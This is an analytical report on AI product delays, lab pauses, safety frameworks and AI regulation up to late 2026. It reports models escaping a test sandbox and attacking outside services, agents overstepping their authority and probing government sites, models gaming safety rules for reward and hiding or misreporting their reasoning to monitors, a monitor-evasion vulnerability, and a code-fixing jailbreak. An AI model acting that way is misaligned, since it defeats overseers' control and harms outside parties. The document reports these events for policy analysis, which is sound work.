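### European launches and the rules behind them

Several AI products have reached the European Union months after other markets. Companies cited laws on personal data and competition, which have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

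By May 2023, Google offered Bard in 180 countries, none of them in the EU. It planned a June launch there but postponed it after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, objected that Google had not given it a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to users' data. Bard became available in the EU on 13 July, nearly four months after its US launch. By then Google had given users clearer information and more controls, and it agreed to report to the commission after three months.

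The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't normally require companies to get permission before a launch. But regulators can fine them up to 4% of their worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would have been about $11 billion. Italy's regulator had also shown it would act when it ordered OpenAI at the end of March to stop handling Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks.

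Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to put off training its models on the public posts of European adults. Meta agreed, then itself decided to withhold the assistant from Europe for the time being, saying that without this data it could offer only a second-rate product there. In March 2025 it launched a text-only version in Europe that it had not trained on European users' data. It could presumably have done this sooner, so at least part of the 18-month gap was Meta's choice. Meta may have withheld the assistant to put pressure on the regulators.

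In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU because the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. The act is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple was openly declaring that it wanted to disable competition where it was already strong.

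Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024, the same month as Americans, but iPhone owners there had to wait until 31 March 2025. The EU had applied its Digital Markets Act to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's, so the comparison supports Apple's claim that the law caused the delay. Some of the wait may have been for translation, since the same update added several European languages. The comparison doesn't support the claim that obeying the law would endanger users, and Apple released the features on European iPhones while the law was still in force.

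*AI #173*, a June 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Apple will not offer its Siri AI in Europe because European law would give rival assistants the same access to users' data. The newsletter calls Apple's security reasons obvious. But Apple would have a commercial reason to refuse even if sharing the access were safe, because it profits if no rival assistant works as well on an iPhone as its own.

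### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Stratechery that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

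The White House issued the order under export controls, laws that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had reported the jailbreak.

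According to thezvi, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix code. Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would repair a program's weaknesses, and a user could work out from the repairs how to attack the original program. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Officials complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not take the problem seriously enough when they called him.

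The flaws found in the demonstration suggested that Fable added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The government had more reason to worry about the method, because the same request might lead Fable to flaws that weaker models would miss. The White House said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. thezvi replied that any fix would take away much of Fable's ability to program, because a model has to recognise weaknesses to write secure code.

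Officials may have acted so fast because they feared being blamed for any attack that followed Amazon's warning. Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons may also have played a part. But the government didn't suspend Anthropic's other models, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to punish the company.

Access returned about 18 days after the order. If thezvi was right that no complete fix existed, the government must have accepted a partial one or changed its mind about the danger.

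### GPT-5.6 and a request from the White House

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. The company at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had reportedly asked for access to the model.

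OpenAI said in its announcement that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If so, officials were deciding which companies would get a better tool before their competitors did.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, because an executive order from earlier that month asked companies to submit new models for review but did not require them to. However, the government had just shut down the best model of a competitor whose chief executive had argued with officials. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best route to a wider release. It also said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computers against attack.

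OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day limited preview. It had expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, so the date probably depended more on an agreed timetable than on anything the partners found. The delay is also a poor example of a company slowing down for safety, because OpenAI described the preview as a condition for releasing the model and defended its safeguards as the strongest it had built.

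### Models held for more tests

OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in the summer of 2025. On 11 July, shortly before the second planned date, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. It released the weights on 5 August under the name gpt-oss.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. So the model had not failed a test, and the delay gave OpenAI time to check for dangers that it could not correct after release. The company may also have had a commercial motive. Moonshot AI published the weights of a strong rival model, Kimi K2, in the same week as the second postponement, and a few more weeks of work might have helped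 OpenAI compete with it. But competition alone probably does not explain the delay, because OpenAI would have had little reason to spend the time on the retraining experiment.

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

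A cancellation is better evidence of a safety motive than a short postponement, because the company gives up the model's income as well as its launch date. OpenAI may have given up fairly little in this case, since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It was also dealing with a security incident that month, and releasing a model that tended to exceed its authority could have badly damaged the company's reputation.

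### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Some holds apply to a company's whole programme for developing advanced models. OpenAI's hold began after its models broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework.

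On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

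OpenAI used the time to separate its research systems from one another and from the internet, and to extend its monitoring. If monitors flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were now expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

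OpenAI paused again a month later, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites, and says it was the second in three months. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found unknown flaws in the software and in OpenAI's own settings, and some reached the live internet.

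OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The discovery of these escape routes suggests that the pause was more than a publicity exercise, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. In October it was still informing outside organisations, more than 100 by then, about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

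### Anthropic's holds in November

Amodei announced several holds on 30 November 2026. News reports sometimes treated them as a single pause, but they affect different stages of a model's life:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.
- It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
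- It began a 14-day wait before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones.

Anthropic's pause on releasing new models was meant to last until the company got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* similarly reports that safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models and had updated both Mythos and Fable in recent months.

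Anthropic delayed training to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Amodei could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay.

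Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. He said the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it.

Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and proposed laws to make them do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

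### The dispute over motive

The companies gave different reasons for the delays, and someone other than the company ordered or asked for only a few of them.

| Release | Who decided | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | Safety, fairness, reputation | 22 months from announcement to Bard |
| First Claude | Anthropic | Fear of speeding up a race | Nearly a year |
| Bard in the EU | Google, after a regulator objected | Data protection | Nearly 4 months after America |
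| Meta AI in the EU | Meta, after a regulator objected to its training plans | Data protection | Nearly 18 months after America |
| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones | Apple | Competition law | 5 months after America |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | More safety tests | 25 days after the July 2025 postponement |
| Claude Fable 5 | White House | National security | About 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Security review | 13 days |
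| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Behaviour in tests | Cancelled |
| New frontier Claude models | Anthropic | Weak safeguards against misuse | No end date in November 2026 |

People disagree most about the recent holds at Anthropic. The best evidence that the company was worried about safety is that it diverted staff to safety and security work. It had moved dozens of technical staff over several months and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is little guide to how serious they were.

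Anthropic's rival Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that slows down while its competitor doesn't can lose customers. Anthropic either cared enough about safety to accept that risk or expected to lose very little.

The usual alternative explanation for the delay is publicity. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, and the share price had briefly fallen below the offer price of $83. On the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, and may have taken it as a sign that the next model was powerful. But other news could have moved the price. Nolan reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. The company did not confirm the rumours, and some experts thought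 they were overblown.

The company's reason for delaying can also differ from its reason for announcing the delay. An Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned the pretraining delay to a reporter by 24 November, before the essay was published and the share price jumped. Amodei may have timed the essay to please investors, customers or critics, even if the company delayed the training for other reasons.

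Days before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. Such criticism would give a company a reason to slow down, whether it agreed with the critics or only wanted the criticism to stop.

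A shortage of computing power could produce a similar delay. Stratechery wrote in June that demand for AI computing exceeded supply, and a company that postpones a big training run can use the chips to serve paying customers instead. The staff transfers don't rule this out, because pretraining staff would have less to do while waiting for chips. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic moved those staff to security work, or why it made the new start date depend on progress in safety.

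Security and computing may overlap as explanations. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was using the six weeks to set up new computing systems that would better protect model weights. If so, it was waiting for both safety and hardware. The evidence mostly shows that a computing shortage was possible, and no one has shown that it caused any of the delays in the table.

Government pressure is easy to establish for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because Anthropic and OpenAI said that officials had intervened, but it is harder to establish for the November holds. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company expecting new rules may want to show that it can behave well, or to influence them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued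 that Amodei's proposals would let established companies, which can afford the lawyers, write the rules and shut out newcomers.

But Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic. He suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next, while Anthropic had adopted only 14 days. A company that wanted rules to suit its existing practice would more likely have proposed 14. The difference can also be used to criticize him, since he thinks a longer wait is desirable but hasn't imposed one on his own company. He might reply that a company can't wait 60 days unless its rivals have to as well.

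thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. As an example of a promise only partly kept, the essay cites the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let work inside the companies. They were supposed to have the same access as employees, but the companies have not given them all of it, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's history therefore gives outsiders some reason to believe that it will slow down, but less reason to rely on it to carry out every commitment in full.

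OpenAI's motives are similarly mixed. Its August and September pauses followed real failures, and OpenAI said the first had caused "great cost and delays" to research. It also needed to reassure customers and governments after its agents had attacked other organisations. Even a purely self-interested company should pause in that position, so we can't tell from the pauses how OpenAI would behave if only its staff knew of a danger.

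### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026 some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing that their companies should stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many staff no longer believed it was safe to release them to the public. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

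According to these people, the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and had found ways around safety rules when cheating earned a better score. They said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given misleading accounts of it.

The two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most staff at two large companies think, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the report in the replies Mills published. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. GPT-6.1 Astra is a known case of a model OpenAI finished and then decided not to release.

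Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it and rivals from copying its answers. It doesn't stop the model from doing harm during training or testing, and the models that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones. Thieves may also steal the weights. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI had written in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

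A company may also have commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself, such as speeding up its own research or selling the results without selling access. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes one option under discussion, in which companies would sell limited products for business, science and mathematics but withhold the full model. In June, Stratechery had predicted that Anthropic would do something like this and describe it as a safety measure. Such a decision could have both commercial and safety motives.

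METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

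## Written criteria: company frameworks, laws and proposals

A company that has just finished a model is badly placed to decide how much danger is too much. It has already spent the money, customers are waiting, and someone can usually explain away a bad test result. A company can instead set the limit in writing before anyone knows which model it will hold back. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by the end of 2025. These documents show what a company has promised and where it has left itself room to decide later, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do.

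### Four companies' rules

Most frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete rule would contain. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, so that meeting the standard keeps the risk below the limit.

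For example, a company might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that its model helps to kill 1,000 people. It might then calculate that if the model enables a tenth of novices to complete a hard step in making a pathogen, its filters must stop 99% of attempts to get that help. If the filters stop only 90%, the company would delay the release.

No leading developer's rules are this exact. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

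| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a restriction | The company's judgement that it can't show catastrophic risk is low | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level", for example in hacking or manipulating people | A model that would substantially contribute to a chemical, biological, cyber or loss-of-control catastrophe |
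| What the company must show before release | A risk report on the dangers, the safeguards and the risk that remains | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable | Working safeguards and a review of the risk that remains |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
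| Whether benefits count | Yes, against the remaining risk | No set weight | No set weight | Listed when Meta plans the model, but with no set weight |
| Whether a rival's release relaxes the rule | Yes, because the promise to delay depends on having a significant lead | Yes, on four conditions | Possibly, because Google may not adopt measures that others don't | Indirectly, because Meta compares its model with those already available |

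In all four companies, insiders decide whether to release a model. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's risk level, and either of them can then approve its release. The Chief AI Officer also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Meta promises to publish a report on each release, with test results and the reasons for the decision, so outsiders can criticise the decision afterwards. It also promises a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a small percentage of its users. Few other companies have a written rule for the first stage of a staged release.

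If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own requirements only if it meets four conditions. It must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition limits how far standards can fall at once, but they could still fall in several steps if two companies take turns being slightly more careful than each other.

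None of the frameworks requires companies to estimate most of the quantities needed for a good decision, such as how long attackers would take to find a substitute or how much honest users lose from a month's delay. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still hold back something harmless.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a framework in operation. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if a model has High capability, and during development too if it has Critical capability. For hacking, Critical means that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

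In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not confirmed this but could not rule it out. That was enough for OpenAI to move work on Astra into isolated test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, tighten the protection of its weights, and pause any activity that did not meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test Astra's hacking ability before release.

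On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given suitable tools and access, met the definition of Critical. It was the first OpenAI model to do so.

The framework then calls for two internal reports, one on what the model can do and one on whether the safeguards are good enough. The internal safety group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule their decision. The restricted rollout began on 3 September.

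The highest danger rating in OpenAI's rules led to a wait of about four weeks and a restricted product. That may have been the right outcome, since refusals and vetting address the specific danger OpenAI found. But the 2025 framework hadn't said what safeguards a Critical model would need. It said OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard while Astra's release depended on it, which loses much of the advantage of setting a rule in advance.

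The standard would have been hard to write much earlier, because nobody in 2025 knew exactly how such a model would behave. The company could still have named the people who would set it, and made sure that some of them had no stake in the launch.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness in rules about release, which do not address harm that a model causes while still in the laboratory. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports Altman as saying that the older frameworks concentrated on releasing finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

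### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the firmest promise of this kind. It defined capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports. The company promises to hold back a dangerous model only while the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

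Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests were ambiguous. If a model passed every quick test of biological knowledge, the company could no longer show that it was safe, but the results didn't show that it was dangerous either. Governments had been slow to act. A company working alone probably couldn't provide the strictest protections, such as securing a model's weights against the best-resourced states.

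The main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Whether he is right depends on what competitors would do with the customers and influence Anthropic gave up. Suppose three careless companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 0.5% chance, for a total of about 3.5%. If the careful company stops and its rivals grow faster as a result, the total falls to 3.3% if their chances rise to 1.1% each, but increases to 3.6% if they rise to 1.2%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so a company that wants to continue can easily believe the estimates that favor continuing.

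Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his own views in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was no longer binding itself in advance, but said it never really had been. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a contract, but it is also a reason to put less trust in the company's next commitment.

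Critics replied that the promise was most valuable in a close race where nobody wants to stop first, which is the situation in which Anthropic has now dropped it. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. A company with even an ambiguous threshold has to explain why it thinks its model hasn't crossed it, while a company that publishes a general risk report can describe each small increase as acceptable.

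The change left Anthropic free to pause, and Anthropic said so explicitly in a later revision. In November it delayed a training run and held back new models, although the written policy apparently didn't require it to. Its behaviour after February therefore suggests that it hadn't simply stopped caring about safety. But outsiders who want to know when it will pause can no longer consult a written rule and have to predict what its leaders will think.

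### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025, two months before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned those industries' practices into 65 weighted criteria under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with a quotation from the framework and a reason for the score.

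The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total a company would get if it matched the best score on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median. This is the study's most useful result, because a company can't plausibly call a practice impossible when a competitor has already adopted it.

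| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk, as banks do. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, but the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The best scores were lowest in risk analysis, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

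Most companies said almost nothing about how they would discover dangers they hadn't already listed. All the companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. They also tended to write that they "may consider" a pause, which doesn't commit them to one. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which the researchers thought could lower standards across the industry.

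Anthropic's score of 34% is a grade for its documents, not a measure of how safe it was. A company could score well by promising things it never did, or badly by doing sensible things it never wrote down. The study checked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality, and the scoring involved judgement. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes risk management, and based their criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author was one of them. Someone who thought AI needed quite different methods from aviation would have chosen other criteria.

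These objections affect the scores more than the main finding, which was that the frameworks were too vague for an outsider to predict a decision or tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Anyone can check that finding by reading the frameworks. The ranking is also out of date, since Anthropic and others have rewritten their frameworks.

### What the law requires before a release

Some governments now require companies to have such a framework. The strictest law is the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It has extra rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

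A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Under the code, the company gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It must judge that the remaining risks are acceptable before it sells the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

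Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and require a company to restrict it or take it off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. Unlike the FDA with drugs, the EU doesn't approve models before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A developer with revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must report serious incidents to the state and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

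California officials cannot use SB 53 to block a release. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the company's own framework, but that is very little for a company that had just raised $81 billion. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies have an incentive to promise little in their frameworks. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy, and says this shows that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

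New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

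The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei immediately called for the order to make testing mandatory.

| Rule | In force | What a developer must do by release | Can it stop a release? |
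|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on the model | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | No |

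In practice the American government has more power than the table suggests. It used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, although the order didn't require it to. The government's power to stop a release comes from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Those laws don't define how dangerous a model must be, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the government's reasons, so companies can't prepare for such a decision.

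### Two proposals on one day

The companies had been proposing laws of their own since the summer. OpenAI published a plan in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it for being much more specific about preemption (federal law overriding state laws) than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Congress could have passed preemption long before the rest of the plan worked.

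Anthropic followed eight days later with a plan for a federal agency. The plan would cover only very large developers, which Anthropic (2026) proposed to identify by revenue and spending. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes some of the duties: developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing a lenient one.

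Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for a law:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
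3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.
5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would create a power to stop a release, which American law lacks. Amodei wants a defined procedure for using it, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The order against Fable could roughly be described in those terms. The fifth principle is the least developed. According to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in the Greek technology magazine InfoCom, the law would allow the government to block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.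 This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also bind the company's competitors.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's version lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on the next one immediately.

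The effect of a wait depends on how much faster the new model works than the old one, because the old one can keep working in the meantime. If the next model can be built s times as fast with the new model's help as with the old one's, a wait of w days adds w(1 − 1/s) days to the work.

| Speed of the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old one | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
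| 10 times the old one | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

When AI gives only moderate help, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its next model by less than a week. The longer waits have a large effect only when AI does nearly all the work, which is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, objected that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The table supports his objection, since even with a 90-day wait the next model arrives sooner than it would have with only the old model's help. The waiting period is better at protecting against a sudden runaway than at slowing progress overall. It also gives people time to examine the new model, although 14 days may not be enough.

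A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*, which has two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

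OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives them a 20% chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity has the advantage of tending to improve fairly smoothly as developers train larger models, while scores on particular tasks can jump.

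This measure would make a poor legal threshold by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a threshold while making its model much more capable by training it to reason for longer. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do.

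### Who writes the rules and who can check them

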